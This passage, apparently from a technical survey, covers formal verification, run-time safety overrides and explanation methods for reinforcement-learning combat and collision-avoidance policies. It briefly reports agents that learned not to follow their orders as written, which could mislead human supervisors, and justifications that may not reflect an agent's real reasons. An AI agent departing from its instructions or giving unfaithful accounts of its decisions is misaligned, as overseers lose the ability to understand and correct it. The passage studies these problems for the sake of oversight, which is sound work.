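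Leading verifiers repeat such splits many times, a procedure called branch and bound. They also replace plain intervals with linear expressions that track shared inputs. A verifier can also split a ReLU into its positive and negative cases, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier can often avoid checking most of these combinations. They tested their method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

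Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. The network scores five instructions, and the one with the lowest score is used: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatch, and splits the problem into two cases only after several repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

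| Claim | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
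| Strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the engineers had not allowed for this when they wrote the claim. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. The developers planned to retrain the network.

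Katz and colleagues also proved that, at one test point, errors of up to 0.025 in every input could not change a network's instruction, although errors of up to 0.05 could. The StarCraft attacker worked under the same kind of limit, $\epsilon$. A proof of this kind would rule out every attack within the limit on one observation, including attacks that no tester had thought of. Extending the proof to all observations at once worked only for small networks.

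### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven teams and 30 sets.

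Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. The 2026 competition included 186 cases based on the original ten claims and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours to prove the first claim in the table. Newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

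α,β-CROWN won the competition and settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 cases in the main track. These included all 18 for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The 18 cases ask whether limited changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, can change its label, so most of the network's ReLUs may never switch between positive and negative. The same verifier settled only 38 of 60 cases on a set of seven-layer image classifiers, which the designers had chosen partly because an earlier run had failed on them. For a combat policy, a claim about small errors in one observation is therefore likely to be much easier to prove than a claim about every enemy position within ten kilometres.

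Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entered in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases on a set of image transformers, while the next best reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the competition would rarely expose a false proof there. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply proofs that can be checked independently. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds its results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

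### From one decision to a whole engagement

A correct turn command at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which follows the network and the vehicle together. The main closed-loop method is reachability analysis:

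1. The analyst defines a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. A verifier bounds the policy's commands over that set.
3. The equations of motion turn the states and commands into a set that contains every possible next state.
4. The analysis repeats this for each time step and checks whether any set overlaps with the unsafe states.

If no set overlaps, every path from the starting states is safe for that number of steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because the calculated sets usually include states that the vehicle can never reach.

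The surplus can grow quickly. Suppose an aircraft is up to 1 kilometre off course in either direction, and the policy corrects half of the error at each step. After ten steps, the true error is at most about 1 metre. An analysis that treats the error and the correction as unrelated adds the correction's range of ±0.5 kilometres to the error's range of ±1 kilometre and gets ±1.5 kilometres after one step. After ten steps, its bound is about ±58 kilometres.

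Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, track such relationships across time steps and split the sets where the bounds are too loose. They tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. The safety claims were true in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved six of the eight. The table compares some of its times with those of CORA, the strongest competing tool.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
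|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools in the comparison solved the last two problems. The docking problem has only four state variables, so a small system is not necessarily easy. The proofs also apply to an approximation that moves each vehicle in short, discrete steps. An AlphaDogfight match could last 300 times as many steps as the longest of these problems.

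An engineer can sometimes prove that a policy stays safe for any number of steps by proving something about a single step. The engineer looks for a set of safe states from which the policy always leads to a state in the same set, so a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. The 2026 competition included 12 cases of this type, with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

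An opponent makes both kinds of proof harder. If the enemy's policy is fixed and known, the analyst can add it to the model as a second network, but the proof no longer holds once that policy changes. To cover an opponent that learns, the analysis has to allow for every manoeuvre the enemy aircraft can physically perform at every step. At 250 metres a second, the aircraft can travel 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so the set of possible positions soon becomes very large. The claim being tested may also be false, because against an equally capable aircraft there may be no policy that guarantees staying out of the enemy's line of fire.

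Akinwande and colleagues assume that the controller knows the vehicle's exact state. A combat policy usually has only sensor readings, so a proof has to cover every true state that could have produced them. This requires a limit on sensor error, which enemy jamming might exceed. If the policy has a memory, its contents become additional state variables. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) mentions separate verification methods for decision trees, but a proof about a decision-tree copy of a policy applies to the original only where the two agree.

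### Overriding the policy

Run-time assurance avoids much of this difficulty because its safety argument does not depend on what the policy has learned. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe its main parts. A monitor predicts where the policy's next command would take the vehicle. A safe set $S$ contains the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking a limit. A backup controller knows one reliable way to do so. In the simplest design, a switching rule chooses between the two commands:

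$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted state is in } S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a policy is flying an aircraft that is descending at 100 metres a second, and the backup controller can slow the descent by 40 metres a second every second. Stopping the descent takes $100^2/(2 \times 40) = 125$ metres, so at this speed the safe set contains only heights of at least 125 metres. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the aircraft drops 10 metres. At 140 metres it predicts a height of 130 at the next check and accepts the policy's command. At 130 metres it predicts 120, rejects the command and starts the pull-up, which ends 5 metres above the ground.

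The guarantee depends on how well the model matches the aircraft. If the pull-up began 0.2 seconds late, the aircraft would start it 20 metres lower and hit the ground. Engineers therefore add a margin for delays, sensor errors and terrain.

In this example the engineer can work out the safe set in advance. When that is too difficult, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it stays within the limits. This takes more computing time, but it avoids the need for an explicit safe set, which is hard to define without making it overly cautious. Other designs intervene less abruptly. An active set-invariance filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Shielding, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. In a wargame, a shield could remove any order to fire on an area containing friendly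 units, if the system knows where those units are.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind for human pilots. When an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls it up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that crashes into the ground cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can crash this way when high acceleration makes them faint. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system took over.

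The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the developers, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, but confirming that figure would require a count of the crashes that still occurred, as well as the number of aircraft saved.

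Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, has a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. A larger safety margin would start the pull-up earlier but interrupt deliberate low flying, which a pilot may need to escape a missile. The same compromise applies to a learned policy. An enemy who knows the margin could try to force the aircraft low enough to trigger the pull-up, then attack it during that predictable manoeuvre.

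The backup can also fail, as the automatic dive recovery in Kruse and colleagues' simulated F-16 sometimes did. Other hazards need their own limits. The US Air Force has developed a companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft and a third system that combines the two. During flight tests of learned policies, a safety pilot can also override the policy with a switch.

### Training policies with limits in place

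Developers can add run-time assurance to a finished policy or also use it during training. Training with it lets the policy adapt to the limits, but the policy may then depend on them. If the backup controller prevents every crash, dangerous commands never cause one, so the agent may not learn to avoid them.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study this, using PPO and SAC, four types of run-time assurance and ten random seeds. They tested the agents with the override on and off. Training with the override always carried a risk that agents would come to depend on it, and PPO benefited from this training more than SAC did. The simple switch with an explicit safe set helped learning most. When the researchers tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and removed unfair differences from the comparisons, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

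More recent experiments show that a policy can benefit from training with its limits in place. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart and to control a quadrotor. Removing both the override and the penalty for triggering it worsened the results on all three tasks. A measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. Because the researchers removed both at once, the result does not show how much each contributed.

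*FAITH* (2026) reports that policies achieved lower returns when they had not trained through their safety filter, because they had not adapted to its corrections. FAITH's filter is learned, so good test results do not provide the guarantee that a proven safe set would.

Filtering can also slow training. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), one combination of filtering and related changes made training five times slower. At that rate, AGAMOTTO's baseline run would take 19 hours, but its limit is six. *Safety Filtering While Training* notes that a different type of filter could be much faster but is hard to design.

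If the override will always be active in service, some dependence on it may be acceptable, since the policy needs to work well with the system around it. Testers still need to know what happens without the override, because a sensor fault could disable it. None of the tasks in these experiments includes an enemy, so the results provide little evidence about how much a limit would reduce performance in combat.

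### Rules that engineers cannot yet write

An engineer can express "do not hit the ground" as a condition on the aircraft's height $h_t$ above the terrain:

$$h_t > 0 \quad \text{for every time step } t$$

Conditions on speed, on distance from other aircraft and on the borders of an exercise area are easy to write. There is no accepted way to write "choose a sound tactic" as a condition. A rule such as "never turn away from an enemy within one kilometre" would forbid a move that good pilots sometimes use to escape. A required win rate of at least 90 per cent is precise, but a monitor cannot use it to decide whether to accept the next command.

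Collision avoidance is a much narrower task than combat, yet even experts in it wrote a claim that 35 networks violated for acceptable reasons. Anyone writing a rule for combat would also have to decide how many losses an objective is worth, which depends on the mission and the commander.

Safety limits cannot replace such a rule, because a policy can satisfy them by doing nothing useful. Nobody died in three of AGAMOTTO's runs, so a limit on friendly losses would have allowed every decision, even though the squad never achieved its mission. An override can also replace a dangerous manoeuvre without showing the commander why the policy chose it.

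## Explanations computed from the policy

Researchers can compute partial explanations of a policy's decisions from its trained network. A local explanation covers one decision, such as an aircraft breaking off its attack. A global explanation describes the policy's behaviour over many situations, for example that it usually manoeuvres to get behind its opponent before firing.

Explanations can also be intrinsic or post-hoc. An intrinsic explanation is a policy that is readable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules that chooses every action. A post-hoc explanation is calculated separately after training, and the network that makes the decisions remains unreadable. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) warn that simple readable policies tend to perform poorly and that post-hoc models can themselves be hard to interpret. They also doubt that a simplified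 model would preserve a strategy that goes beyond human expertise.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the policy's action. Suppose an aircraft turns away and a display plausibly attributes the turn to an approaching missile. A tester can remove the missile from the policy's inputs and run the network again. If the aircraft still turns away, the missile was not necessary for the decision.

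### Splitting the expected return

Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain or lose from each action. An ordinary Q-value combines everything into one number. To split it, the designer divides the reward into named components, such as hits and survival, and trains a separate estimate for each. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected return from component $c$, the total is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

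In an invented example, an agent can attack or turn away.

| Action | Hits | Survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Turn away | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference | +3 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

The agent attacks because it expects to gain an extra 3 points from hits and lose only an extra 2.5 on survival. The table also shows that the choice was close. If survival counted 20 per cent more, both actions would be worth 0.4, and with any greater weight the agent would turn away. This calculation applies only to the current choice, because the values are for an agent that then follows its existing policy. To make the agent more cautious throughout the fight, an engineer would still have to retrain it.

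During training, all the components have to assume the same future behaviour. After a step to state $s'$, the algorithm finds the action $a^*$ with the highest total value and moves each component's estimate towards

$$r_c + \gamma \, Q_c(s',a^*)$$

If each component were instead estimated using the action best for that component alone, the estimate for hits might assume an all-out attack while the estimate for survival assumed an immediate retreat. No aircraft could achieve the sum of the two.

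An agent of this kind adds up the components and takes the action with the highest total, so the explanation faithfully shows how it compared its options. The values are still predictions, and an agent that predicts a loss of 3 points from attacking may lose 6. The table also doesn't explain why the network predicted −3, because the network behind each component is as hard to interpret as before.

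Decomposition provides weaker evidence about a PPO agent because the network that chooses its actions is separate from the one that estimates value. Developers can split the estimated value into components, but they then need to check that the components account for the actions the agent prefers.

### Reward decomposition in a simulated dogfight

In *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023) used reward decomposition to evaluate and debug an agent's behaviour in two example cases. The group extended the method in a longer study in 2024. They had earlier produced an agent that flew in three dimensions and had an unexplained weakness. When it fought a copy of itself from symmetrical starting positions, one side did better, and which side did better depended on the region of the fight.

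The group moved to a two-dimensional simulation to make the agent's decisions easier to interpret. The aircraft flies at 100 to 250 metres a second and has nine possible actions, which combine changes in speed with left or right turns and include doing nothing. The agent trained against an aircraft that moved at random.

The reward has three components: pointing the agent's nose at the enemy (weight 0.4), being behind the enemy (0.4), and keeping a suitable distance for firing (0.2). Each component has its own deep Q-network.

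In one situation, the enemy was in front of the agent and within firing range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. The expected reward for this action came more from aiming and from the agent's position behind the enemy than from distance. Every other action had almost as high an expected reward, which surprised the researchers. They thought speeding up and turning right should have scored clearly lower because it would put the agent in front of the enemy. The values also changed abruptly between moments close together, so a person would struggle to follow them during a fight.

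The researchers therefore averaged each component's share of the total expected return over four tactical regions. The table shows the largest component in one of the four quadrants they examined, with the aircraft 2,000 metres apart. An angle of 0 degrees in the second column means the agent points straight at the enemy, and 180 degrees in the third means the enemy points straight at the agent.

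| Region | Agent's angle to the enemy | Enemy's angle | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Up to 45° | At least 135° | Aiming |
| Offensive | Up to 90°, except head-on | Any | Aiming |
| Defensive | Over 90° | Over 90° | Aiming |
| Neutral | Over 90° | Under 90° | Position behind the enemy |

The rewards for aiming and position had equal weights in training, but the agent's expected returns from them differed. This is not necessarily a fault, because expected return also depends on how much of each reward the agent can obtain, and pointing at an enemy may be easier than getting behind one.

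Differences between mirrored situations are harder to justify, because nothing in the simulation favours left over right. In the neutral region, the position component was largest on both sides, but the shares differed. The researchers suspect that random starting positions gave the agent unbalanced training. The differences shrank at shorter distances. In training, the opponents started less than 2,000 metres apart, so the agent may have had less practice at longer distances.

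Two simulated fights showed how the imbalance could affect the agent's behaviour. In both, the agent started 1,000 metres from an aircraft flying in a straight line. When the target was behind it on the left, the agent turned sharply left, lined up with the target and closed in. When the target was behind it on the right, the agent turned right but did not close the distance. After 20 seconds of the second fight, the distance component favoured speeding up and turning left, but slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the position component. The researchers concluded that the policy was at fault and that they could not have found this explanation without decomposing the reward. Retraining the agent with balanced starting positions would test whether the random starts caused the problem.

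### Large components and decisive ones

A component can account for most of the expected return without determining which action the agent chooses. In another invented example, the agent again chooses between attacking and turning away.

| Action | Aiming | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Turn away | 8.1 | 1.5 | 9.6 |

Aiming provides 80 per cent of the expected return from attacking, but its value is slightly higher for turning away. The agent attacks because of the distance component. A map of the largest components would wrongly suggest that aiming determined the decision. This error is most likely when all actions have similar values, as in the dogfight example, because small differences then determine the choice. Explaining why the agent preferred one action requires the differences between actions as well as each component's share of the expected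 return.

The researchers also propose comparing the agent's priorities with a pilot's. They thought, for example, that a pilot in the defensive region might give more weight to getting behind the enemy than to aiming at it. Such a disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the agent or the pilot is right. Andrulis and colleagues point to the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which went against long-established human wisdom and helped AlphaGo win. An expert who judged the move only by expectations would have rejected it. For the dogfight, simulating fights in which the agent follows each priority could settle the question better than the decomposition can.

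*MIXTAPE* applies decomposition to wargames. The software company Kitware developed the tool with Penn State University and funding from the US Army. It replays battles in StarCraft II and other simulators and charts the rewards that agents receive for different goals, such as reaching an objective or fighting the enemy. These charts show rewards already received, whereas the dogfight explanations show the rewards an agent predicts for each available action. They would have quickly shown that AGAMOTTO's high-scoring squad earned nothing from combat, but not what the squad predicted would happen if it attacked. Kitware's account includes no measurements of how accurate or useful the explanations are.

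Decomposition also requires rewards that people can understand. *MACIE* (2025), which proposes a causal method for explaining groups of agents, notes this limit and adds that decomposition doesn't extend naturally to rewards that emerge from collective behaviour. If one aircraft draws the enemy away and another shoots it down, a score for hits would credit only the second, even though the first made the hit possible.

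### Measuring the influence of each input

Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the policy's inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the policy's output when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

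This is the average change in the output when input $i$ becomes available, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

Suppose a policy attacks with a probability of 20 per cent when it receives neither the enemy's distance nor its heading. The probability rises to 50 per cent with the distance alone, 30 per cent with the heading alone and 90 per cent with both. The distance raises the probability by 30 points when it is added first and by 60 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 45 points. The heading adds 10 or 40 points, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full rise of 70 points.

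Raz and colleagues used Shapley values in their study of the high-speed vehicle. The exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. A unit in OpSim has 17 inputs, which form 131,072 subsets. The StarCraft agent's 287 numerical inputs form more than $10^{86}$, so an analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of them.

The result also depends on how the analyst removes an input. A network needs a number in each position, so the analyst replaces the missing input with an average or with a value from another situation. This can create impossible combinations, such as an enemy that is 500 metres away according to one input and beyond radar range according to another. The policy's response to such a combination may have little to do with its behaviour in a real fight.

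Saliency maps highlight the inputs to which the policy's output is most sensitive. A common version calculates how fast the value of the chosen action changes with each input:

$$\left|\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

If the policy receives a map, a saliency method produces a second map that highlights the most influential pixels. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines saliency with reward decomposition and an analysis of flight paths to track how an agent's priorities change over time.

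Such a map shows only which pixels the output is sensitive to, but people easily read intentions into it. If a gap in the enemy line is highlighted just before an attack, an observer may conclude that the agent has found a weak point and plans to break through. A tester can check this interpretation by moving the gap to see whether the attack moves with it, or by closing the gap to see whether the agent still attacks in the same place.

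Earlier research has used this kind of test to challenge explanations based on saliency. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) cites a counterfactual analysis of saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning, and the title of that analysis calls the maps "Exploratory Not Explanatory". On this view, a map can suggest what to test but should not count as the explanation. *MACIE* similarly objects that saliency maps do not answer "what if" questions or provide a causal justification.

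*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) trains a small causal model to summarise the main reasons why a policy's expected reward varies. Training tests the explanation by comparing the small model's responses to interventions with the detailed simulation's responses to the same interventions, and it brings the two closer together. This supports a causal claim better than a saliency map does, at least for the kinds of intervention used in training.

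### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different action. An analyst can look for the smallest such change:

$$\min_{s'} d(s,s') \quad \text{such that } \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy prefers in state $s$, and $d$ measures the distance between two states. The explanation might be that the aircraft would have turned away if the enemy had been 200 metres closer. The analyst finds this by running the policy on the changed state, so the explanation correctly describes what the policy does in those two states. It is useful only if the changed state could occur, and a different measure of distance may produce a different explanation.

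Researchers trained a simulated fighter aircraft with double deep Q-learning to decide when to engage. They then compared factual and counterfactual scenarios to explain how it weighed competing goals and limited resources. Such comparisons suit a commander who wants to know, for instance, whether the aircraft would still have attacked with fewer missiles left.

Finding out what would have happened if the aircraft had acted differently takes more work, because the analyst has to force the other action and simulate the rest of the fight many times against an enemy that responds. The result depends on the simulator and the enemy's policy as well as on the agent. If the enemy just repeats its original moves, turning away may look much safer than it would be.

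Explaining the behaviour of a team of agents is more complicated. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for multi-agent learning and adapted several to simulated air combat. They report that the methods gave insight into the agents' behaviour and that such analyses can support strategic planning and help train military personnel. They also conclude that a lack of explainability holds back military use. Such insight is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but each explanation must be tested separately to see whether it is faithful to the policy.

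*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that the important events in a team may also be far apart. A missile may hit because another aircraft changed course a minute earlier, and an explanation of the moment of firing would miss this. MIXTAPE looks for coordination by grouping agents by the activity inside their networks. Two aircraft may show similar activity because they are working together or because both are reacting to the same enemy. Changing what only one of them observes and watching the other would help distinguish these cases.

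### Behaviour summaries

A commander may have no time to examine thousands of separate decisions. Summary methods select a few moments that are supposed to represent the policy as a whole. One of them, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent many times and looks for states in which the choice of action matters most to the expected return:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

It then assembles short clips of the states with the highest importance, $I(s)$. If the best action in a state is worth 5 and the worst −5, the importance is 10. If every action is worth about 5, the importance is close to 0 and a clip of that state is unlikely to appear.

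HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own value estimates, so a summary can miss the agent's worst mistakes. An agent that fails to predict that it is about to hit the ground may give all its actions similar values, and HIGHLIGHTS would then treat the moment as unimportant. The 2024 dogfight agent gave nearly equal values to all nine actions in a position where the researchers thought one was clearly worse.

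Summaries also show only states that occurred in the recorded runs, so, like ordinary tests, they seldom include rare situations. The dogfight study describes explanations from such clips as anecdotal and therefore not representative of the whole policy. Its maps partly avoid this problem because they come from querying the network directly at chosen angles and distances. They can include positions the agent never reached in a fight, but the network's estimates are least trustworthy there.

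Other summaries group similar states. MIXTAPE represents a policy as a state machine, a diagram of a small number of situations and the transitions between them. Kitware reports that these diagrams were particularly valuable for understanding failures and noticing when agents departed from expected behaviour. Grouping can also hide a failure. If a diagram treats all low-altitude attacks as one situation, it will not show that the policy crashes only when the attack begins in a steep dive.

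### Decision-tree copies

A decision tree is a set of questions such as "Is the enemy within 900 metres?" and "Is it in front?", each with two branches. Every path ends in an action. To copy a policy, researchers record what it does in many states and fit a tree that gives the same actions. A person can follow one path to explain a single decision, or read the whole tree to understand the policy's general behaviour.

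A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 endings, which a pilot could learn, but one with 15 levels can have 32,768. According to the 2024 dogfight study, small trees in earlier work performed worse than the networks they copied, and trees large enough to match the networks were no longer easier to read. Andrulis and colleagues likewise say that rules quickly become incomprehensible when there are many of them.

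A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Over the 15,000 steps of a full-length AlphaDogfight match, a copy that agreed with the policy 99 per cent of the time would still differ from it on about 150 commands. These differences might be harmless, or they might all fall in the few seconds that decide the fight. A better test measures agreement separately for critical moments and for situations in which the policy is known to fail.

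Developers can avoid the question of faithfulness by having the decision tree control the aircraft, because its rules are then an exact account of each decision. In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two techniques for air combat. If a small tree wins nearly as often as a network, an armed force may reasonably prefer the tree. The comparison has to include strong and unfamiliar opponents, because a small tree may do well only against predictable ones.

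### Orders in natural language

*AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent whose actions are readable sentences. The simulator, ReLeGSim, came from an earlier study by the German armed forces. One side attacks an area with several companies of tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and reconnaissance units, and the other defends it.

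In an early version, the agent chose among 58,000 actions at each step. The later version writes one order of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. It can tell a company to observe an area, hide in a forest or attack from the left. The system removes words that make no sense at the time, such as the names of destroyed units. A human operator can read each order and change it before the units carry it out.

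The network first learned to write valid sentences, losing reward for grammatical errors and for departures from sample sentences. The plan is then to reward the commanding agent for the outcome of the battle. An order therefore faithfully states what the agent has chosen for its units to do, provided the simulator carries it out as written, but it doesn't give the reason. The agent might order an attack from the left because the enemy's flank is weak, or only because attacks from the left usually worked in training scenarios.

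The meaning of an order can change when another learned agent receives it. Möbius and colleagues describe earlier research in which one agent guided another through a maze with short sentences, and the receiver learned to correct flaws in the messages. This improved performance, but it also meant that the receiver did not always follow the messages as written, so a human supervisor who read them could misunderstand the plan. Möbius and colleagues propose rewarding their own subordinate agents for carrying out each specific task, which should help keep the agents' actions consistent with their orders.

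Other systems add explanations in words for pilots or staff officers. Liu, Yang and Huang (2026), in *Optimizing air and missile defense strategies with explainable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, evaluate an agent on its interceptions, ammunition use and engagement timing. They describe its justifications as transparent and suited to command staff. Good results on these measures don't show that the justifications are faithful, because an agent can intercept a missile for one reason while its justification gives another.

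### The Chinese claim of a self-explaining agent

In 2024, press reports said that Chinese scientists had built an air-combat AI that could explain its actions. Chen, in *Breaking the black box* in the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the system gives humans the reasons for its moves, and presented it as the solution to a problem that had baffled militaries for years. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024) named the developer as Zhang Dong of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian.

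These reports probably describe *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2024), since its method matches and Zhang is a co-author. Yang, Zhang and colleagues use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new observations arrive, to calculate how important each decision is and how likely it is that a manoeuvre serves a particular intention. They then use these results to change the agent's reward and training.

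The researchers tested the method in simulation and report effective and credible manoeuvres, a much narrower result than the press reports suggest. The explanation comes from an added model that assigns a probable intention to the agent's manoeuvre. If that model gives an 80 per cent probability of evasion, the manoeuvre fits the pattern its designers call evasion. The policy may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention. Better performance after retraining shows that the labels were useful to the developers, but the new reward could have helped even if some labels were wrong.

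In the same group's next study, *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test their explanations more directly. For crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fight together, they use a Bayesian network to find the key decisions in a flight and Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to them. They then redesign the policy's inputs and check the explanations by removing inputs in further simulations. They report that the redesigned policy performs as well as the original and is easier to interpret.

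Removing inputs is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than the explanation alone, but it can miss an input that matters only rarely. Suppose a missile warning appears in 1 fight in 1,000, and the policy wins half of those fights with the warning and none without it. Removing the warning lowers the overall win rate by 0.05 percentage points, which a test of 1,000 fights could not detect. The input would look unnecessary, although the aircraft needs it to survive a missile attack.

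### Why ordinary situations reveal little about rare ones

A network can respond to an input in one part of its range and ignore it in another. Suppose a policy always gives attacking a score of 2 and calculates the score for retreating from the share of ammunition left, $m$:

$$\text{retreat} = \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - 10m)$$

With 80 per cent of its ammunition left, the policy gives retreating a score of 0 and attacks. Small changes in the ammunition level $m$ do not affect the score for either action, so a saliency map shows ammunition as having no influence. The same is true whenever more than half the ammunition remains. At 20 per cent, the policy gives retreating a score of 3 and retreats. If nearly all the recorded fights end with plenty of ammunition left, thousands of accurate explanations would not reveal that the policy retreats when ammunition is low.

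An analyst who knew this formula could predict the change. In a large network, the relevant part may stay inactive throughout the recorded fights, so a decision tree trained on those fights would have no examples to learn it from. If the policy also had little training with low ammunition, it may behave arbitrarily when ammunition is low.

Average shares of the expected return hide rare behaviour, just as average win rates do. If survival accounts for 60 per cent of the expected return in 999 states and none of it in the thousandth, where the aircraft flies into the ground, survival's average share still rounds to 60 per cent.

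Explanations are more informative about rare failures when testers find the failures first. Adaptive stress testing or an adversarial policy can find a fight that the policy loses, and an analyst can then decompose the values just before the mistake. If the survival component was high, the agent did not predict the danger and may need more training in such situations. If the component was low and the agent attacked anyway, the reward may give too little weight to survival. A counterfactual search can then show how much the situation must change before the policy selects a better action, and new simulated fights can check whether that action prevents the loss.

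## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still give people a wrong idea of the agent. To test whether it helps, researchers can show it to some people and not others, then compare how well each group predicts the agent's actions, finds its faults or decides when to follow it.

To predict what an agent will do, a person needs a mental model, which is an internal picture of how something works, built from experience. For example, a pilot may believe that an uncrewed wingman will always protect its leader. If the wingman's designers rewarded it only for kills, this mental model is wrong, and the pilot may discover the mistake during a fight.

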